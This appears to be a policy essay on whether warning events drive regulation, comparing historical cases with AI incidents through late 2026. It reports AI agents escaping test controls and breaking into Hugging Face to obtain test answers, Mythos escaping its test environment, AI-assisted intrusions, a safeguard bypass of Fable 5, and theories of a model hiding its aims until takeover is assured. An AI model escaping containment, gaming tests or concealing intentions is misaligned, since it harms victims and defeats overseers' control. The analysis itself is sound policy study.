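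Birkland lists other differences between earthquakes and hurricanes that would also matter for a warning. Nobody can forecast an earthquake days ahead, so people dread earthquakes more and can't rely on evacuation. The big earthquakes kept striking one state. It was also easier to win support for reducing earthquake damage, because engineers could strengthen buildings, while reducing hurricane damage often means stopping people from building by the sea.

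Birkland links two laws California passed in 1986, including one on the safety of essential buildings such as fire stations, to the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. California had already had disasters of its own, so these laws were not purely anticipatory. But they show that harm elsewhere can lead a government to act when local experts are ready to explain it.

Larger disasters don't necessarily lead to more prevention. In Galanis's (2026) mathematical model of climate policy, a disaster convinces people that the danger is real but also destroys wealth, which makes prevention harder to afford. Moderate disasters in the model can prompt prevention, while severe ones can reduce it even as public demand for action rises, particularly where politicians are impatient. This result is theoretical and isn't based on a record of past disasters. If it holds, a warning that does no damage has an advantage,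 provided it can convince people, because the money for prevention is still there.

### An ozone hole, two reactors and a satellite

Four famous events allow a wider comparison. The discussion of the first three draws on The Option Space, a newsletter about AI and international relations, which examined whether "warning shots" lead to international agreements. In the newsletter, a warning shot means any event that makes an extreme future risk vivid to policymakers and the public, whether or not it does harm.

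#### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Industry fought regulation for a decade, although the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which has since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

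The Antarctic ozone hole looks like an excellent anticipatory focusing event, since only a few researchers live under it and no wave of skin cancer had forced governments to act. The Option Space stresses, however, how much was ready beforehand. The UN Environment Programme had already brought governments together. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had been working on substitutes it could sell, so it came to support a treaty it might otherwise have fought. Ronald Reagan's administration disliked regulation but backed strong limits, partly because Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing.

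The discovery of the ozone hole probably made the Montreal Protocol easier to get, but it is hard to tell how much easier. Governments had already signed a framework agreement on ozone in March 1985, two months before the discovery was published.

#### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. Birkland found that Congress did little in response. However, a presidential commission's report led the nuclear regulator to change its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its plants and compare their performance.

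Governments abroad sent observers and reviewed their own rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, started a programme of safety inspections in 1982, but only for countries that asked. The Option Space explains that no treaty followed because the accident had harmed no other country and had exposed faults that Americans could fix themselves.

#### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people and later resettled another 210,000. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. Within five months of the explosion, countries had negotiated two binding conventions through the IAEA, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping the countries affected.

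Chernobyl was a disaster, so it is a benchmark for how much real harm can change policy. It changed a good deal quickly, but the conventions that followed required fairly little. Governments had to tell their neighbours about an accident, which the Soviet Union had failed to do. A convention on the safety of the reactors themselves came only in 1994.

After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world formed an association modelled on the institute that the American industry had set up after Three Mile Island. Even when a warning doesn't lead to an agreement, it can lead to a design that others copy after the next event.

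The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. This may be partly because the conventions adopted after Chernobyl in 1986 already existed. Counting new treaties can understate a later event's influence if an earlier event already led to the treaties that were needed.

#### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, an 84-kilogram metal ball with a radio transmitter. It was harmless, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Soviet officials had announced a successful test of such a rocket in August, but the American public had paid much less attention. The satellite was harder to dismiss because anyone with a suitable radio could hear it pass overhead. A much heavier one followed a month later with a dog on board, and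 in December the first American attempt to launch a satellite exploded on the launch pad.

Within a year of Sputnik's launch, the United States founded NASA and a military research agency, and passed a law to fund the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. The House of Representatives had voted down federal aid for building schools in both 1956 and 1957, which suggests that the satellite changed some votes. Sputnik meets all four parts of the test for an anticipatory focusing event, more easily than the comet does. The signal was unmistakable, no missile had struck the United States, and new laws and agencies followed that would probably not have come so soon without it.

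Much of the response, however, was a rush to acquire the same capability. American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and the United States built long-range missiles in large numbers. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The test is whether policy changed because of a signal, so a government can pass it and still make the danger worse.

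The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, led to more restraint. The Option Space notes that within a year the two countries set up a hotline and agreed to ban most nuclear tests. Wider agreements on nuclear weapons followed in 1968 and 1972. The crisis showed both countries what they could lose, whereas Sputnik had shown them what they could gain from a better rocket.

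### Five conditions, and how they fare

The Option Space draws on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 to identify five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning shot. One is an existing institution with the expertise and standing to bring governments together, as the IAEA did in 1986. The others are a clear cause, harm that crosses borders so that several countries have a stake, political incentives that favour cooperation, and a workable solution.

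The three warnings that moved domestic policy had no part in deriving these conditions, so they make a reasonable test.

| Condition | Comet impacts on Jupiter, 1994 | Y2K | H5N1 bird flu, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes: NASA, though reluctant | Partly: audit and budget offices, with new bodies from 1998 | Yes: health agencies and WHO |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes, but not which machines had the fault | Partly: a known virus, but an unknown chance that it would spread between people |
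| Harm across borders | No harm to anyone | Very little before 2000 | Yes, in Southeast Asia |
| Aligned politics | One House committee in 1994, NASA by 1998 | Largely, by 1998 | Mostly, despite resistance in the House |
| Available solution | Yes: a telescope survey proposed in 1992 | Yes: two standard repairs | Partly: drugs and a slow vaccine, with a faster one still to develop |

The availability of a solution is the explanation that fits these cases best. In each case, people had worked out at least part of a response before most politicians became interested, as Kingdon's theory would predict. But a solution was not enough on its own. The pandemic plan existed in draft for more than a decade before 2005, and the telescope survey went six years without a serious budget.

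The condition that a threat must have a clear cause holds only in a weaker form. Officials knew what kind of threat they faced, but not how likely it was or, with Y2K, where to find it. Even the ozone treaty only partly meets this condition. When countries signed it in September 1987, scientists were still flying aircraft through the Antarctic ozone layer to establish that CFCs had caused the hole.

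Institutions helped, though governments could create some of them quickly. The president's Y2K council began work less than two years before the deadline, and the international centre less than one year before. This was possible because their job was temporary and mostly involved getting existing organisations to talk to each other. An institution could also delay preparation, as NASA did when it left Shoemaker's plan underfunded.

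Aligned politics is the hardest condition to assess, because observers usually infer it from whether a law passed. Judged that way, the condition can never be proved wrong. It is useful only when someone can point to a change that came before the outcome, such as DuPont's decision to support limits on CFCs.

Governments can act at home without first seeing harm abroad. The comet hurt no one, and Y2K had hardly hurt anyone when Congress funded repairs. But people did need to believe that the danger could reach them. The deaths in Southeast Asia mattered to senators because a virus can travel, and they would have mattered much less if the cause had been a contaminated well.

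This failure is weak evidence against The Option Space's argument, which concerns treaties. A government that wants to search for asteroids can pay for the telescopes itself, and every other country benefits without signing anything. A treaty needs many governments to accept limits or burdens together, so it makes sense that shared harm and aligned incentives would matter more for treaties. Judged by whether they produced a treaty, all three warnings failed, even though two led to billions of dollars of preparation.

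The choice of measure also affects how the pandemic cases rank. The Option Space says that the 2003 SARS outbreak led to stronger international health rules in 2005 but no new treaty. Those rules were legally binding, so SARS could reasonably count as a success. COVID-19 led to a new treaty in 2025, but it took more than three years to negotiate, the United States stayed out, and nobody has direct power to enforce it. A count of treaties would rank COVID-19 above SARS, even though SARS led to binding rules faster.

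The Option Space chose cases that were well documented, often came up in debates about AI, and differed in how much cooperation followed. Including failures was better than studying only successes, but well-known events are still an unrepresentative sample. The newsletter describes its conclusions as "a rough map of what might matter".

Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations, and all the cases here would cover only a few of them. Agreement among the three successes is also weak evidence, partly because they were not picked at random. Even in a random sample of three, all would have a solution ready an eighth of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) if only half of all successful warnings had one.

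A better study would list warnings before anyone knew their outcomes. It might include every asteroid of a certain size that passes closer than the Moon, every new animal virus that infects people, and every failed emergency exercise, and follow each for a fixed period. Birkland's work on potential focusing events did something like this for disasters. A similar list of near misses and precursors would be long, but it would include forgotten warnings.

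## What AI demonstrations and incidents have changed so far

Since late 2022, governments have had a series of possible warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). Some were capability demonstrations, and others were incidents in which an AI system or someone using it did limited harm. Several led to policy responses, but so far these are mostly voluntary schemes, bills that have not passed and laws that do not yet bind anyone. Birkland allowed two years for an event's effects to appear, and most of these events happened in 2026, so any judgement of them is provisional.

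### ChatGPT and the first round of AI policy

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Similar systems already existed, but few people outside the field had used one. ChatGPT was open to anyone with a web browser, so ministers and voters learned what the technology could do at about the same time, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires.

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models, and further summits followed in Seoul and Paris. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in 2021 that mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT was released, legislators added duties for companies that make general-purpose models,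 and the act became law in 2024.

ChatGPT easily meets the first three parts of the test for an anticipatory focusing event. The fourth part is whether the change would have come then anyway, and the answer differs by policy. The AI Act would have come anyway, and EU member states had begun drafting a clause on general-purpose systems before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT probably made the rules on those systems stricter but did not create them. It played a larger role in creating the summits and institutes, since no government seems to have had comparable plans beforehand.

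The US Congress did very little. A bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards, but Congress did little to follow this up, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety tests with the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order had given the American testing institute much of its work. Trump's administration kept the institute in the Commerce Department and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

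### Mythos and the orders of spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new Claude model called Mythos. Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could secure important software before anyone else built a similar model. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing.

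On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and three other banks among those summoned. The Bank of Canada met Canadian lenders that Friday, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

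Bessent was worried partly because banks had warned that advanced models could endanger the systems through which they pay each other, Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*. The main system, Fedwire, carried 54 million transfers worth $283 trillion in the first three months of 2026, and no private alternative could handle that much. Bank leaders had raised similar fears for years and were already working with the Treasury on backups. Mythos made this old concern urgent, much as the bird flu cases of 2005 had done for flu experts who already had a draft plan.

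For a few weeks, a large policy change looked possible. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that developers might have to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with medicines. The order the White House drafted was much milder. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked copy, most of which told federal agencies to secure their own networks. The draft also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Developers could volunteer their models for government testing up to 90 days before release, and the draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

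Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of the heads of the leading AI companies. About three hours before the ceremony, when some of them were already flying to Washington, the White House called it off. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had phoned that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary testing would turn into licensing and slow American companies in their race with China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

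Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the testing period from 90 days to 30. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks won the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary, although others wanted to make testing compulsory. The order gave agencies 60 days to devise classified tests of how well models can hack and to decide which models the scheme should cover.

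*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, concludes that worries about Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach of the administration". It points out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's center test their models before release, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies.

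Less than two weeks later the administration went much further when the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and the general-use Fable 5. According to Anthropic, as reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody. The government also held back OpenAI's latest model. By the end of June it had lifted the restrictions on both companies.

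Mythos clearly meets the first two conditions, because it was a specific announcement and no AI-driven cyberattack had yet caused a national disaster. It only just meets the third. The order went further than a speech or a hearing by setting up a clearinghouse and a testing programme, but it required nothing of developers. The export controls were compulsory but lasted only a few weeks.

On the fourth condition, an administration that disliked AI regulation probably would not have issued such an order that spring without Mythos, but it might well have done so later in the year. Soon after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar abilities, also to a select group. If Anthropic had kept quiet, officials would probably have received much the same warning from OpenAI within weeks or months. The new capability therefore deserves more credit for the order than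 the company that announced it first.

### Repairs made and rules announced

The most useful response to Mythos may have come from companies that owned vulnerable software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used their private access to the model to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them. Anthropic gave them the few weeks' head start they needed by holding the model back, and they did not need an order from the president.

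The government's own testing framework moved more slowly. The White House outlined it to a handful of technology companies in August. By 10 September it had not published the details, and more than two dozen advocates from the left and right had asked it to, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the document. In early December Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of a new "SI Force" (for "super intelligence"), was reminding companies of commitments they had made in a "White House Accord". The administration was evidently still relying heavily on the companies' cooperation.

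Y2K had a similar division of labour, with companies making most of the repairs and the government helping them share what they knew, as the Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to do. Leicht and Phillips-Robins doubt this approach would work for other dangers. A browser maker can release a fix in days, but vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take years, so a few weeks' warning that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be much less useful.

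They also worried that the June ban might make developers hesitate to tell the government if they found a dangerous ability in their next model, for fear of having the model shut down.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, including one it had not yet released, could hack. The models were running as agents, which carry out tasks with limited human direction. They got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

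California later alleged in a complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models or applications that customers use. In its own report, published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had also compromised parts of its research infrastructure.

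Other companies then looked for similar cases. Anthropic searched its records and found three in which its models had escaped a test and broken into someone else's systems, and Meta disclosed one on 6 August. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter essay from that month, reports these cases and describes Anthropic's as less serious than OpenAI's.

The break-in fits best as a precursor of a much larger danger, that people lose control of AI systems able to do serious damage. It was not a near miss, at least for Hugging Face, since the attack succeeded, but "small disaster" seems too strong for a break-in that involved five datasets and no reported interruption of service. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. A count like that could serve as an indicator, as WHO's published count of human bird flu cases did in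 2005, but OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, according to the complaint.

### What Congress and California did

On 23 July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. A company without a working switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million. The second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and transparency reports. Its sponsors took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

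Both ideas were older than the event that drew attention to them, as Kingdon would expect. California's legislature had passed a kill-switch requirement in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received two letters on 3 August. In one, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing. In the other, fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the incident "unprecedented and alarming" and told the company to preserve all relevant data. A month later Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write security standards for agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would press federal contractors to meet them. Sabin (2026) observed in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* that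 Washington had been slow to respond and that AI bills had made little progress. The same week, American officials were urging other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI.

The most serious attempt at a law came from the Senate, apparently prompted more by a researcher's resignation than by the break-in. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. People familiar with the Senate talks told the news site Semafor that his resignation was the main motive for the bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating.

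The talks looked promising for less than a month. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By 16 September there was almost no chance of passing anything before the November elections, and by 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

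California went further. In September Newsom signed two laws, one to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new models and the other to create a register of AI auditors. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. In the complaint, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and heavily edited documents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

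The fines would be small. California law allows $2,500 per violation by each defendant, and the state has named two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, though a court may count violations differently. The orders Bonta wants would force OpenAI to change its practices, and they probably matter more than the fines.

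| Response | Begun | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Not passed; Lieu wants a vote before the new Congress meets |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Not passed |
| Attorneys general's letter | 3 August | A demand to preserve data on the incident, with no new rule |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 3 September | Not passed |
| Senate "duty of care" talks | September | Stalled by 29 September |
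| California's two laws | Signed in September | Enacted; deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | Before a court in San Francisco |

Lieu has since joined the House Democratic leadership, and in late November he was still pressing for his bill in the session between the elections and January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January. Before the elections, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. But Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, thinks he may have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects on which the parties often agree.

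In Washington, the break-in has led to letters, investigations and bills but no law, so it does not yet meet the third condition there. California's laws are a change of policy, but legislators introduced both in early 2025, well before the break-in, so at most it helped them pass. The lawsuit applies existing California laws. Only five months have passed, however, and Congress took more than a year to pass an oil-spill law after the *Exxon Valdez*, a far more visible disaster.

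OpenAI's spokesman called the attack a warning about increasingly capable AI, and in September the company urged Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements. The nuclear industry, by contrast, had played down the accident at Three Mile Island. When California sued, though, OpenAI replied that the case was about a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Oil companies had used a similar defence in 1989 by talking to Congress about spills in general.

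### Earlier signals that drew little response

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes the reaction to the break-in as puzzling, because events over the previous nine months had already shown most of what the break-in did. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Anthropic's coding tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The news made front pages, and Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. By the new year, hardly anyone was discussing the case.

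Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. AI did about three quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including some about victims of domestic violence. In May, the security company Dragos reported that Claude had also been the main technical tool in a break-in at a large Mexican water utility. Claude identified the systems that run the utility's physical equipment as a target, though the attackers had shown no earlier interest in them. The attackers failed to get into those systems.

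Even the escape from a test had a precedent. In April, Anthropic disclosed in a 244-page technical document that Mythos had broken out of its test environment and, without being told to, posted on public web pages. On 1 July, the security company Sysdig described what it believed to be the first criminal operation to run ransomware attacks with AI from start to finish, but few people outside the security industry noticed.

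*What Makes a Warning Shot?* attributes much of the difference to who delivered the message. In July, two leading AI companies told the public that the incidents mattered. The details of the Mexican attacks came from lesser-known security firms, and Anthropic never announced that case separately. The explanation also fits the events of April, when Bessent acted after the country's biggest banks had warned him.

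The espionage case suggests that an authoritative messenger is not enough, though one may be necessary. Anthropic reported the case prominently, and the same company got the Treasury's attention five months later with Mythos.

Several other things had also changed by July. Officials could blame the espionage on a foreign government and treat it as one more case of Chinese hacking, and the harm from the Mexican attacks fell outside the United States. In the Hugging Face break-in, an American company was at fault, any attorney general could write to its chief executive, and the AI had chosen its victim without a human attacker. Officials had also just been through Mythos and the June ban, and a run of events usually moves policy more than a single one. Each of these differences would have made a stronger response more likely in July, so we can't tell from the record how much the messenger contributed.

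Coxon's resignation suggests that a warning's persuasiveness depends partly on who gives it. The resignation revealed no new capability and harmed nobody, yet senators reportedly found it more persuasive than an attack by 700 agents. A company may gain customers by announcing how dangerous its model is, but a researcher who resigns gives up a well-paid job, which makes the warning easier to believe. However, Coxon resigned only weeks after the attack, and senators might have paid much less attention to his resignation without it.

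### Cryptography in December 2026

The newest case began when AI companies found weaknesses that no known attack had used. Cryptography protects bank logins, private messages and software updates with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer could solve some of them quickly, so governments have been moving to *post-quantum* standards, which rely on different problems.

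On 30 November Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical, though Anthropic described itself as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secret communications, told operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. In an accompanying statement, the NSA and two other government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

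Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

The two announcements were easy to confuse because Anthropic's had just reduced confidence in the standards the NSA wanted everyone to adopt. Otto (2026) presented Anthropic's announcement as background to the NSA's in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still thought businesses should adopt the new methods quickly.

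In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the attack announced on 30 November. Both companies had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when, and they were not publishing their methods. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) that "the world is not ending".

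Leicht and Phillips-Robins had feared that the June ban would lead companies to hide such discoveries, but these two do not seem to have done so here.

The case clearly meets the first two conditions. It meets the third less well, because the NSA's advice set no new deadline. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved federal agencies' deadline for completing the switch from 2035 to 2030, and another existing rule requires new national security systems to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. The clearest change so far is in the companies' own plans. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected the switch to take several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. They made that decision knowing what they had found, so it very probably depended on the discovery. Other companies may follow, but Google had already chosen 2029 for reasons related to quantum computers.

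The work resembles the Y2K repairs. The NSA's advice starts with listing every system that uses the old methods and finding the equipment that nobody can update. But officials chose the 2030 deadline and could postpone it, which was impossible with Y2K. Doubters also have no equivalent of the Y2K clock tests, because the companies have good reason to keep their methods secret from attackers. Almost everyone who has to pay for the change must therefore take the word of two AI companies and the NSA that the danger is real.

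## Whether AI demonstrations can take the place of a disaster

Many people who worry about AI hope for more warnings like the one about cryptography in December 2026. They think an alarming enough demonstration could do for AI what a disaster does for other dangers, without the deaths. Their hope depends on five premises:

1. A convincing demonstration will come before serious harm.
2. Decision-makers will read it as a sign of danger, and not as progress, marketing or proof that safeguards work.
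3. It will lead them to prepare, and not to race faster.
4. A workable remedy will be ready, with someone responsible for it.
5. The response will be fast enough and will last.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. They aren't independent, because one unmistakable demonstration would make several of them more likely, so the actual chance would be higher. Even so, someone can find each premise fairly plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

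### Whether a warning comes first

Early work on AI safety often assumed that no warning would come. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, associates this view with the theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. An AI system able to take control from people would presumably behave well until it was sure of succeeding, so everything would look fine until it was too late.

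The essay gives three reasons to expect clumsier failures first. Companies keep retraining and replacing their models, so a model with aims of its own might act before it was ready because it expected to lose its chance. AI systems are also very good at some things and poor at others, so one might overestimate its abilities. For example, it might be excellent at breaking into servers but fail to account for people reading the logs. Finally, progress might be slow or stall, leaving more time for partial failures. The essay appeared before the Hugging Face break-in, which one reader later described as the kind of failure the essay had discussed.

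People only see the failures that somebody catches. If a company catches its models misbehaving 80 times one year and 8 times the next, the models may have become safer or better at not getting caught, and nobody can tell which from the count alone.

Whether a demonstration can take the place of a disaster also depends on the kind of danger. A break-in has a victim who can report it, but an AI system that could help someone make a dangerous virus might do nothing visible until someone used it that way. Nobody could responsibly demonstrate that danger by making the virus in public. Even after an outbreak, investigators might never learn that AI had helped, just as scientists still have not settled where COVID-19 came from.

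There has already been a warning about hacking, and the break-in was at least a partial warning about loss of control. Biology is the worst of the three cases, because the evidence will probably be test results that few people can check. A warning is much more useful when somebody can find out what went wrong. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Maybe" and compares AI with aviation, where investigators study every crash exhaustively.

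### What people would take it to mean

When a company announces that its model can break into every major operating system, investors may see progress and rivals may see advertising. Officials may conclude that the safeguards work, because the company held the model back and no disaster followed. People in the near-miss experiments were often similarly reassured.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks her own side has been careless in assuming that smaller disasters will win everyone over. She dismisses that idea as a "fantasy of easy, free support" in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025).

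A lack of public support is probably not what holds governments back from regulating AI. In a seven-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), even the less popular designs for regulation scored above the midpoint of the scale. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, while political ideology and trust in government made no difference. A demonstration would therefore not have to win over one political camp, but the survey cannot show that frightening people would raise their support.

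Governments may also respond to a different AI danger from the one that most worries safety researchers. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) quotes the privacy specialist Simon MacDougall, who told a conference in Dublin soon after President Trump's June order that it was "not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". He thought timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine all mattered. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University pointed to society's "very low tolerance for harm to children". A law to protect children from chatbots might be excellent without reducing the danger from engineered viruses.

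*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes how its author ignored a habit known to be unhealthy until a routine blood test showed high triglycerides, then changed almost immediately. The test only put a number on a risk the author already knew about. But a blood test comes from a laboratory with no stake in the result, and doctors broadly agree on what counts as high. AI has no equivalent scale, and companies often test their own models.

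Some people in AI safety think these worries underrate politicians' instinct for self-preservation. Oil spills and floods seldom threaten the people who write the laws, so lawmakers can wait for one to happen before acting. An AI system that escaped everyone's control would threaten presidents too. They argue that leaders who understand this will take it as seriously as a possible war, without anyone having to die first. Governments grasped the power of the atomic bomb before anyone had detonated one.

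The American government responded to the danger of a German bomb by building its own. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they failed to agree on the terms and built tens of thousands of warheads. Leaders who feel personally threatened by AI may likewise be thinking of a rival's AI and respond by building their own.

### Preparation or a faster race

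Sputnik showed that a harmless demonstration can start a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that even a frightening demonstration may fail to stop a race already under way.

In the model, two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any mental task a person can. The country that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The model uses five quantities:

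- *V* is the value of a safe AGI.
- *I* is what the leader has to invest.
- *π* is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- *D* is what each country loses if it is not.
- *S* is the follower's share of the value.

The leader's expected payoff, *L*, and the follower's, *F*, are

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

A country would rather lead than follow if L is greater than F. The expected harm from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, because a disaster would hurt both countries equally whichever of them caused it. Subtracting F from L therefore cancels that term. Tan expects the winner to take nearly everything, so S is close to zero. The difference is then πV − I, and a country wants to deploy first whenever V exceeds I/π, however terrible the disaster would be.

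Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if L is above zero, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where each country expects to lose by deploying but to lose even more by letting its rival go first.

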